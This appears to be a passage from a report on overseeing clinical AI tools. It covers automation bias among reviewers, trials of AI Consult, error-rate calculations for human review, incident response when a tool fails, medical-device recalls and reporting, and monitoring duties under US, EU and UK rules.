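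The 12.2 points probably overstate the benefit of showing the argument, because GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote one (80% of cases, against 75% when it gave a single diagnosis). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group no longer had a significant advantage. They note that this comparison excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference.

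Other studies of AI explanations have conflicting results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that may account for the difference. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

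For drug A, the tool could show the patient's clearance beside the matching row of the dose table, so a doctor could check the dose in seconds. An image-reading model can mark the slice where it detected bleeding, which makes a false alarm easy to reject. When the model misses a bleed, it marks nothing, so the radiologist has to search the whole scan to find it.

### How many errors human reviewers catch

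Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong output or miss a problem the tool did not flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the best-known measurement, from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

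| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so an expert's signature is weak evidence that the expert caught any mistakes. The AI was simulated, and 30% of its suggestions in the main set were wrong, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists would miss a real tool's errors.

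The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are, so a hospital needs its own measurement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a useful measure from an earlier review, which is how often people change a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice. If radiologists read 200 scans before seeing the output, get 180 right and then switch to a wrong answer on 9 of those 180, the rate is 5%.

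One way to reduce reviewers' bias toward accepting a model's output is to have them record their own answer before they see it. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they decide first. Recording an answer first takes longer, so a department might require it for a random sample of routine cases and for every case where an error could be fatal.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter method in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. According to the trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, physicians learn how accurate the model usually is and see a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The signal can only help if confidence is low when the model is wrong. With the EMM, 23% of the tool's errors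 would have carried the highest confidence rating.

### Two studies of AI Consult

AI Consult reverses the usual order of review by having the clinician enter a decision before the model comments on it. The clinician still has to judge whether the comment is right. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but the tool flagged his raised heart rate and advised her to check his heart. She listened, heard a sign of a heart defect, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed it. The model had no access to the heart sound, and Njeri says she would have sent the boy home if the tool had not advised the check.

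Korom and colleagues evaluated AI Consult across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool, and physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Judging by the other figures in the paper, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

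Those ratings depend on what clinicians wrote down. The tool prompts them to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The raters also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, funded the study and helped analyse it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

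The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues then ran from April to July 2025, with 103 clinicians at 16 clinics. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

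After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the result was compatible with odds from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, which readers could easily miss.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The expert panel again rated diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool, and linked none of the 33 deaths and hospitalisations to it. That is reassuring about common harms, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones.

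The two studies suggest that AI Consult improves what clinicians record and probably some of their decisions, but its effect on patients' health is unproven. Both used GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. A better model might give better advice, but clinicians would still have to act on it.

### When the model is more accurate than the reviewer

Human review is harder to justify when the reviewer would do worse than the model alone. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the results as progress towards AI that surpasses doctors. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On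 more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

All the cases were simulated. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The news site TechCrunch pointed out that specialists or teams usually handle cases as difficult as the journal's, but neither took part in the published study. That study also compared the system with physicians working without it, so it does not show whether physicians who reviewed its diagnoses would have improved them or made them worse.

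In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, so those with access apparently failed to benefit from many of its good answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* argues that the value of such tools may depend on how their output fits into a physician's reasoning, as well as on the model.

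Whether review helps depends on the tool's accuracy, the share of its wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the share of its correct outputs that they make wrong. If reviewers correct 40% of the wrong outputs and make 3% of the correct ones wrong, review reduces the total number of errors only when the tool's accuracy is below about 93%.

| Per 1,000 cases | Tool is 90% accurate | Tool is 98% accurate |
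|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs before review | 900 | 980 |
| Errors corrected | 40 | 8 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 27 | 29 |
| Correct after review | 913 | 959 |

The same reviewers reduce total errors with the weaker tool and increase them with the stronger one. At these rates, review stops helping once the tool is about 93% accurate. But the table counts all errors equally. If the eight corrected errors would have been fatal and the 29 new ones are minor, review is still worth having.

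Supporters of mandatory review can argue that nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong, so someone has to check them all. Reviewers may also have information that the model lacks, as Njeri did once she had listened to the boy's heart. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still catch its errors if the two make different mistakes. The argument assumes that reviewers will recognise a wrong output, but the mammography study shows how often they can fail to do so.

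Staff who must approve hundreds of mostly correct outputs a day are likely to stop checking them properly, so selective review, which gives them fewer cases and more time for each, may be better. This assumes that the hospital can identify likely errors beforehand, but it will miss shared errors.

The EMM test shows how much better radiologists would have to be at correcting errors for selective review to match full review. If they reviewed all 2,919 results and corrected 60% of the 592 errors, they would fix 355. If they reviewed only the 1,302 scans on which at least one model disagreed, they would see 454 of the errors and would have to correct 78% of them to fix as many. Having more time for each scan might make that possible. But selective review would still miss the 117 bleeds that every model missed, which a hospital could not accept if nobody else was going to read those scans.

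For now, hospitals should keep mandatory review wherever a wrong output could cause serious harm, because simulated cases can't show that removing it is safe. For low-risk outputs, such as suggested appointment times, they can review the uncertain cases and a random sample of the rest. Before a hospital relaxes review of a high-risk tool, it should measure how many errors its own reviewers correct and how many they introduce. This takes a lot of data. If a tool is 98% accurate, 3,000 labelled cases contain only about 60 errors. If the hospital estimates that reviewers correct 40% of those errors, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

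## Responding when a model fails

A reviewer who catches a wrong output can correct that patient's care, but the hospital has more to do if the same fault may have affected other patients.

Suppose the department with the 10,000-scan image reader has four equally busy scanners, and a software upgrade to one of them lowers the tool's sensitivity on that scanner's images from 90% to 60%. Over the next month, the tool misses 20 of that scanner's 50 cases instead of 5. Its overall sensitivity falls only to 82.5%, which is still above the 80% monthly limit in the illustrative plan. A radiologist could easily be the first to spot the problem, by noticing that several missed cases came from the same machine.

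Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, advise hospitals to make concerns about a model easy to report and to tell the person who reported a concern what happened next. Staff who never hear back will probably stop reporting.

### From the first signal to closure

1. Protect patients now. The department hides the tool's output for the suspect scanner, tells the radiologists on duty, and has them read that scanner's waiting scans first. It doesn't need to know the cause yet.
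2. Preserve the records. Staff suspend deletion and save the logs, scans, settings and version numbers before anyone attempts a repair. A vendor that can update the tool remotely might otherwise destroy the evidence.
3. Find who was affected. The search starts from the last date on which the hospital knew the tool worked, which may be well before the first complaint. Here the log would list 2,500 scans since the upgrade.
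4. Identify the cause. Staff compare failed cases with successful ones and rerun stored scans. If the tool now does just as badly on scans from before the upgrade, the scanner is probably not to blame.
5. Choose a remedy that fits the cause.
6. Test it on stored scans from all four scanners, including the failed ones, and then in silent mode. With 50 positive scans, an estimate of 90% sensitivity has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The test can show a recovery from 60%, but it cannot distinguish 90% from 85%.
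7. Restart, with weekly checks at first.
8. Report and close. The hospital tells patients whose care changed and closes the incident once results have stayed normal for an agreed period, such as three months. Reports to regulators usually have to go out much earlier.

The amount of work in step 3 depends on how staff used the output. Radiologists in this department read every scan, so the hospital can search their reports for the 20 missed cases and check whether the delay harmed anyone. If the hospital had used the tool to decide which scans to leave unread, radiologists would now have to read about 2,350 unflagged scans, which would take about 390 hours at ten minutes each.

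### Who may override, suspend and restart

At a conference in November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the US patient safety organisation ECRI, urged hospitals to decide who has authority over a tool before they introduce it. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports his remarks and distinguishes three powers. The holders and evidence listed in the table are suggestions for the image reader.

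| Power | Who might hold it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Override one output | Any clinician who uses the tool | Their own judgement, with the reason recorded |
| Suspend the tool | The radiologist in charge of the shift, day or night | A credible suspicion |
| Return it to use | The AI committee, advised by someone who did not make the repair | Passed tests on stored scans and in silent mode |

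Suspending the tool should require less evidence than restarting it. If the radiologist suspends the image reader by mistake, some patients wait longer for a report, but a committee that restarts it too early exposes every new patient to a known fault. The balance is different when a department cannot cope without its tool, and that department needs a working fallback before it can safely suspend the tool.

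A suspension can also be partial. The department could hide the output for one scanner, much as the Bern intensive care unit stopped only the first-hour alarms. If the tool keeps running in silent mode, staff can still collect the data they need to find the cause.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | Cause it fits | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | All scores have moved by about the same amount | The new threshold may be wrong after the next update |
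| Repair the data feed | A field is empty, renamed or in the wrong unit | The repair may disturb other models that read the same feed |
| Recalibrate | The ranking still works, but the probabilities are too high or too low | The average may be right while one group's probabilities remain wrong |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed | The model may learn from records that its own alerts altered, and make new errors |
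| Roll back | The trouble began with a new version of the tool | Old faults return, and the old version may not suit new equipment |
| Withdraw | No repair works, or the benefit is too small | Staff may lack the time or skill to do the work themselves |

Changing the threshold is quick, but it works only if everyone's scores have shifted by the same amount. Suppose a mammography tool recalls women who score above 60, and a scanner upgrade adds 15 points to every score. A threshold of 75 then recalls the same women as before. If the upgrade adds 15 points only for women with dense breast tissue, a threshold of 75 is right for them but misses cancers in other women who score between 60 and 75. The department should therefore compare how scores have changed in different groups before it changes the threshold.

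Recalibration is simple when only the frequency of the condition has changed:

new odds = old odds × (new odds of the condition ÷ old odds of the condition)

When 2% of scans showed the condition, a flagged scan had a 27% chance of showing it, or odds of 180 to 490 (0.367). If the frequency halves to 1%, the formula multiplies these odds by 0.495. The new odds are 0.182, or a 15% chance, which matches the positive predictive value in the first worked example. The formula gives a wrong answer if the condition has also started to look different on scans.

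Finlayson and colleagues describe causes that take longer to repair, such as a change in diagnosis codes. A model built on one version of the international codes may be inaccurate after a hospital adopts the next version, because the definitions differ. Staff can map some old codes to new ones, but where no clean match exists, Finlayson and colleagues recommend retraining the model. Usually only the vendor can do that, and the retrained model may need a new regulatory review unless the regulator has approved a plan for the change in advance.

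### Michigan's sepsis alerts in April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital suspended the first version of Epic's sepsis model after COVID-19 suddenly changed its mix of patients. Many of the new patients had a fever from the virus, so fever became weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis. Nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital's AI governing committee, whose chair co-wrote the letter, turned them off three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission.

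Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). They applied the same threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
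| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that accounts for only part of the rise. If the hospitals had lost only patients who never set off alerts, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been a share of 14%. The rest of the increase came from sicker patients, false alarms or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures show a heavier workload but do not confirm the letter's claim that the alerts were spurious.

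The suspension was still reasonable. Even a correct alert started a routine designed for bacterial sepsis, which might not suit a patient with COVID-19. Staff were also stretched, and Karandeep Singh, who worked on both papers, said in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. The loss was probably small, because only 7% of all sepsis cases in Michigan's earlier validation were ones that the model flagged and doctors had not treated with timely antibiotics.

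The hospital could perhaps have acted sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had reached 15% two weeks after the first case. A weekly threshold for alert volume would have prompted a review then, without waiting for nurses to complain. Neither paper reports when the alerts resumed or compares patient outcomes with and without them.

### When the scanner or the AI tool is updated

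The Royal College of Radiologists describes two failures that began with routine software updates. In the first, reported in a 2023 study by de Vries and colleagues, a breast screening site upgraded its mammography software, which changed the contrast and processing of the images. The AI tool had not changed, but its recall rate tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all examinations. If radiologists had followed those flags, the site would have recalled large numbers of healthy women.

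The team set a new threshold for the upgraded software. The recall rate returned to the expected level, and the tool was still highly sensitive to both screen-detected cancers and interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Checking the interval cancers mattered because a higher threshold can reduce recalls by missing more disease. Rolling back the AI tool would not have helped, because its version was not the cause.

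In the second case, the AI tool changed. A department updated software that counts and measures lung nodules on CT scans, then noticed discrepancies and audited scans that both versions had processed. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up.

The college does not say which version was more accurate, so a department cannot decide from the audit alone whether to roll back. The audit does show a danger for patients whose nodules doctors are tracking. A nodule that measures 8 mm with the old version and 9 mm with the new one appears to have grown by 42% in volume, even if it hasn't changed. Until the department decides which version to trust, it can measure a patient's old and new scans with the same version.

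### Working without the tool

Withdrawing a tool is safe only if staff can do its work, and they may have dropped a habit that used to protect patients. In a hypothetical case from the college, a radiographer sees an abnormality on a child's head scan but doesn't alert anyone, assuming that the AI triage tool will move the scan up the queue. The tool is not approved for children, and the report is delayed by several hours. The department then keeps the tool for adults and moves all children's head scans to the top of the list.

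Staff may also lose skill. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that overreliance on mammography software made radiologists less likely to detect disease. Those radiologists were still using the software, so the evidence doesn't show how well they would read mammograms after it was withdrawn, or how quickly they would regain any lost skill.

A hospital that withdraws a failing tool may not have enough radiologist time to take over its work. If the tool cleared 6,000 of the 10,000 monthly scans without a radiologist, withdrawing it would add 1,000 hours of reading a month, the work of six or seven full-time radiologists. A hospital that has already cut those posts can't fill them again in a week. Hospitals should therefore arrange a fallback, such as reserve readers or an agreement with another hospital, before they rely on such a tool.

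Staff should rehearse the fallback. The college recommends simulations in which they practise overriding incorrect outputs away from patients, and Health Data Management suggests drills to test whether the protocol works. For the image reader, a drill could run as follows:

- The department hides the output for one shift without advance notice to the radiologists, while the tool continues in silent mode.
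- A colleague watches the silent results and steps in if an urgent scan has waited too long.
- The department records how long the shutdown took, how long patients with the condition waited, and which cases radiologists missed.

At least one drill should take place at night, when the people who normally run the tool are at home. Radiologists can check for lost skill by reading a stored set of scans without the tool each year and comparing the group's sensitivity with its sensitivity before launch.

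### Reporting incidents outside the hospital

A hospital sees only its own cases, so it may attribute a single missed finding to bad luck when other hospitals have had the same problem. Three external channels collect such cases.

| Channel | Who reports | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow Card scheme, run by the UK medicines regulator (MHRA) | Hospitals and their staff | An event that caused or almost caused an injury, or affected someone's diagnosis or treatment |
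| The FDA's device-report database, MAUDE | Manufacturers, importers and healthcare facilities, some by law | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred |
| ECRI's Problem Reporting Network | Clinicians and healthcare organisations in the US | Any suspected AI error, including one that staff caught in time |

The Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to send a Yellow Card report whether or not the vendor is involved, and also to use the hospital's own incident system. The report should include the software version, device identifier and error logs, which the vendor may have to supply. Departments can also use the college's AI registry to find and warn other hospitals that use the same tool.

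In the US, medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a problem, or 5 days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. These rules suit a broken device better than a tool that is expected to make some errors. If an image reader with a stated sensitivity of 90% misses a case, it is hard to say whether the tool has malfunctioned.

ECRI has run its free, confidential reporting network since 1972 and extended it to AI errors in August 2026. Its staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and issue hazard reports if they identify a safety risk. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 35% were unsure whether they had, and 9% said an error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.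 The sample is too small for a national rate, but the share who were unsure suggests many errors never enter any reporting system.

### What studies of recalls found

A recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a product, and for software it may be just an update. Two studies matched lists of FDA-authorised AI devices to recall records: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

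| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%), in 182 recalls | 43 (4.8%) |
| Time since authorisation | 43% of recalls came within a year | Median of 458 days |
| Most common problem | Diagnostic or measurement errors (109 recalls) | Use that differed from what the manufacturer expected (12 recalled devices) |

The last row differs partly because Lee and colleagues sorted the causes manufacturers gave for each recall, while Ren and colleagues counted the problems mentioned for each device in incident reports and safety notices. Usage problems are a reason to examine training and workflow before blaming the model.

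Both studies found more recalls among devices without a reported clinical study. In the newer one, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without such a study and 2.6% of those with one. The association was weaker after Ren and colleagues accounted for other differences between devices. For devices whose study information was missing, the estimated risk of recall was 39% higher, but the result was also compatible with a slightly lower risk.

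Hospitals can't assume that a recall ends the problem. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. The low recall rates are also weak evidence of safety, because the study left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. A vendor could fix a serious error without the error appearing in the figures.

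### Why gradual decline goes unreported

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but their own breakdown by product type puts the share at 82% at most. Either way, most of the devices had few reports or none.

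The reports contained little that would help an investigator. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not say whether the reporter was a health professional. Manufacturers had classified two events as deaths, but neither report suggested that the device was responsible. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate error rates from the counts. A device may have many reports because it is dangerous, because it is widely used or because its manufacturer is conscientious about reporting.

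Gradual decline is very hard to detect in such a system because each report describes one event. Babic and colleagues imagine a model that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The model is badly calibrated, but no single prediction is enough to prove it, since even a patient whose true risk is 80% may be healthy.

A missed finding gets reported only if someone discovers the disease, realises that the tool had processed the scan, and decides that the miss is worth reporting. If the image reader normally misses 20 findings a month and staff report 1 in 100 of them, they will file one report every five months. If the misses double, they will file one every two and a half months, and nobody is likely to notice the difference. Clinicians who find a tool useless may just ignore it and report nothing.

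Of the 43 recalled devices in the study by Ren and colleagues, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. Incident reports can reveal a sudden or unusual fault, but finding a slow decline in performance requires regular measurement across many patients. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report every three months on changes in a device's training data or conditions of use.

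### ECRI's contract with the FDA

The FDA has paid for work on such measurement. Schabacker revealed the contract on 18 November 2026, saying that ECRI would help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use and was looking for US hospitals to take part. He gave no value, timetable or hospital names. ECRI (2026) formally announced the award on 3 December and said its purpose was to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices.

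*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a contract from the FDA's device centre under which ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from deployed devices and publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. Participating hospitals will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group.

Pooled data could provide the usage counts that MAUDE lacks. The results will depend on whether the hospitals can supply good reference labels. Hospitals that volunteer may also monitor their tools better than most. Recruitment runs until March 2027. If data collection begins only after recruitment ends, the first full year of results will not be available until spring 2028.

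## Who is required to monitor

No general US rule requires hospitals to keep measuring the accuracy of their AI tools, so ECRI has to look for volunteer hospitals. The European Union and the United Kingdom require more, especially of manufacturers, but some of the EU duties have not taken effect yet. The table shows the requirements as of 5 December 2026.

| Who owes the duty | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
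| Manufacturer | US: report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | In force |
| | US: get advance approval for planned updates | Voluntary |
| | US: disclose how predictive tools in certified health records work | In force until 28 December 2026 |
| | US: monitor generative AI devices after release | Under discussion, not yet proposed |
| | EU: surveillance under medical-device law | In force |
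| | EU: monitoring under the AI Act, for AI in medical devices | Adopted; applies from 2 August 2028 |
| | Great Britain: post-market surveillance | In force since June 2025 |
| Hospital | US: report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices | In force |
| | US: Joint Commission certification, URAC accreditation | Voluntary |
| | EU: monitor high-risk AI devices and keep their logs | Adopted; applies from 2 August 2028 |
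| | England: manage clinical risk under NHS standards | In force |
| Clinician | All three: no separate duty to monitor a model | Ordinary professional duties apply |

### Manufacturers in the United States

A manufacturer has device duties only if its software is a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explain the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

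- It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads medical images fails the first criterion, so it is a device. A program that lists three suitable antibiotics and shows the guideline passage supporting each one could meet all four criteria.

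The FDA loosened its reading of the third criterion in its January 2026 final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one recommendation instead of a list was a device. Such software may still legally be a device, but the FDA now does not plan to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA calls this "enforcement discretion".

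An answer tool that gives the single correct dose of drug A might now benefit from the FDA's revised guidance. But Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", and FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* describes the change as confusing, because software still fails the criterion if it gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output. The FDA also stopped listing time-critical use as a reason for failing the criterion, according to the National Law Review. A sepsis alert could still be a device for other reasons, such as doctors being unable to see why the score is high.

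Besides filing the incident reports described earlier, device manufacturers must investigate complaints and tell the FDA when they correct or remove a product to reduce a health risk. They generally do not have to measure a product's accuracy in routine use. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz explains that the FDA's quality rules require new verification after a design change, but a generative model's performance can drift without a design change. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the rules without knowing that its tool had become worse.

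### Updating a model within an approved plan

A manufacturer that significantly changes a device usually needs a new FDA review. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device, lets the manufacturer get approval for certain changes in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks.

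Suppose the maker of the image reader plans to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan requires a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 94% on a sealed test set.

| Change | Test result | Allowed without a new FDA review? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain for a new scanner | Sensitivity 91%, specificity 95% | Yes |
| Retrain for a new scanner | Sensitivity 94%, specificity 90% | No, specificity is too low |
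| Extend the tool to children | Any | No, the plan does not cover children |

The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A plan makes it easier to repair a model whose performance has declined, but someone still has to detect the decline. Hospitals should ask to see the test limits, because an update can satisfy the plan and still perform badly on their own scanners.

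### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Comments closed on 19 October. The agency's page says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt its ideas. The law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

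The paper describes three kinds of monitoring after release, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026):

- The manufacturer repeats the tests from before release and compares the results with the original pass marks.
- Independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- The manufacturer watches for drift.

The FDA asks how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and others, and whether AI agents could do some of it. It also asks how a manufacturer should detect changes to a language model that another company supplies. One idea is a voluntary, confidential file in which the model's developer describes the model and commits to giving notice of updates. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

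The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues that it should, because a study before release tests one version on one population, while monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells engineering and regulatory services to device companies, and those companies would save money if they could sell a product sooner.

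The exchange shifts some of the risk to the first patients. Suppose the FDA knows only that a tool makes a serious error in 1% to 4% of its outputs, and hospitals use it 100,000 times a month. If the true rate is 4%, each month before anyone finds out brings 3,000 more serious errors than a 1% rate would. Clinicians who reviewed 300 random outputs would expect to find 12 serious errors at the higher rate and 3 at the lower one, so a review could quickly show which rate is closer to the truth. The exchange is defensible only if the manufacturer must do that review early and the FDA can stop sales when the result is bad.

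Lenz says the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. In her experience, the FDA has also been reluctant to accept evidence gathered after release in place of evidence gathered before it, even where its guidance allows this. The agency is trying a version of this approach in its TEMPO pilot, in which companies collect real-world data without first obtaining authorisation. MedTech Dive names one participant, Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

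### The end of the US disclosure rule

For predictive tools in health records, the main federal duty has been to supply the 31 facts described earlier. Most of the rule that ends this duty takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026).

Nonalgorithmic points out that the rule also ends vendors' duty to apply risk management to these tools. The FDA does not consider many of the tools to be devices, so their developers will have no specific federal duty to monitor them after release. The old duty never covered every vendor, since certification is voluntary, but most large vendors seek it because hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes.

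### Manufacturers in the European Union

EU medical-device law already requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device throughout its life. They must report serious incidents and any statistically significant rise in less serious ones that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. The second duty addresses the weakness that Babic and colleagues describe in single-event reports, because a doubling of ordinary misses could be reportable even if no single miss was, though the manufacturer still needs someone to find and count them.

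The AI Act adds a second set of duties. Under the Act, a provider is a company that puts an AI system on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one professionally. An AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside conformity assessment. Its provider must plan and run a monitoring system and design the tool to log events automatically. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* interprets the logging duty as covering versions, inputs, outputs, times, user actions and overrides, a list similar to MedLog's fields.

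An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties. They now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. They apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as software that ranks emergency calls.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for existing systems. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A system for reading medical images first sold in 2027 could therefore be exempt from these duties for years, although medical device law would still apply.

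Manufacturers complained of double regulation, and the AI Act and device law do overlap. A provider can use one set of technical documents for both and add AI monitoring to its existing surveillance plan. The amendment also lets the European Commission lift particular AI Act requirements where device law gives equivalent protection. Until it does, manufacturers have to check both laws.

Neither law fully solves the problems that arise when a firm buys a language model from another company. A firm that builds a clinical tool on such a model takes on the provider's duties, and the model's developer is supposed to give it the information it needs. *Governing medical AI* warns that the firm may have no way to force a developer outside the EU to comply, unless it made supplying the documents a condition of purchase.

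### Manufacturers in the United Kingdom

New surveillance rules for Great Britain took effect on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan for each device, gather data on its performance and safety, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

In England, suppliers of health software to the NHS must also meet a clinical-safety standard called DCB0129, whether or not the software is a medical device. The supplier must appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards. It must then write a safety case, a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risks are acceptable, and review it when it changes the product.

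### Hospitals

US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Those that receive federal funds must also make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Neither duty requires a hospital to calculate a tool's sensitivity.

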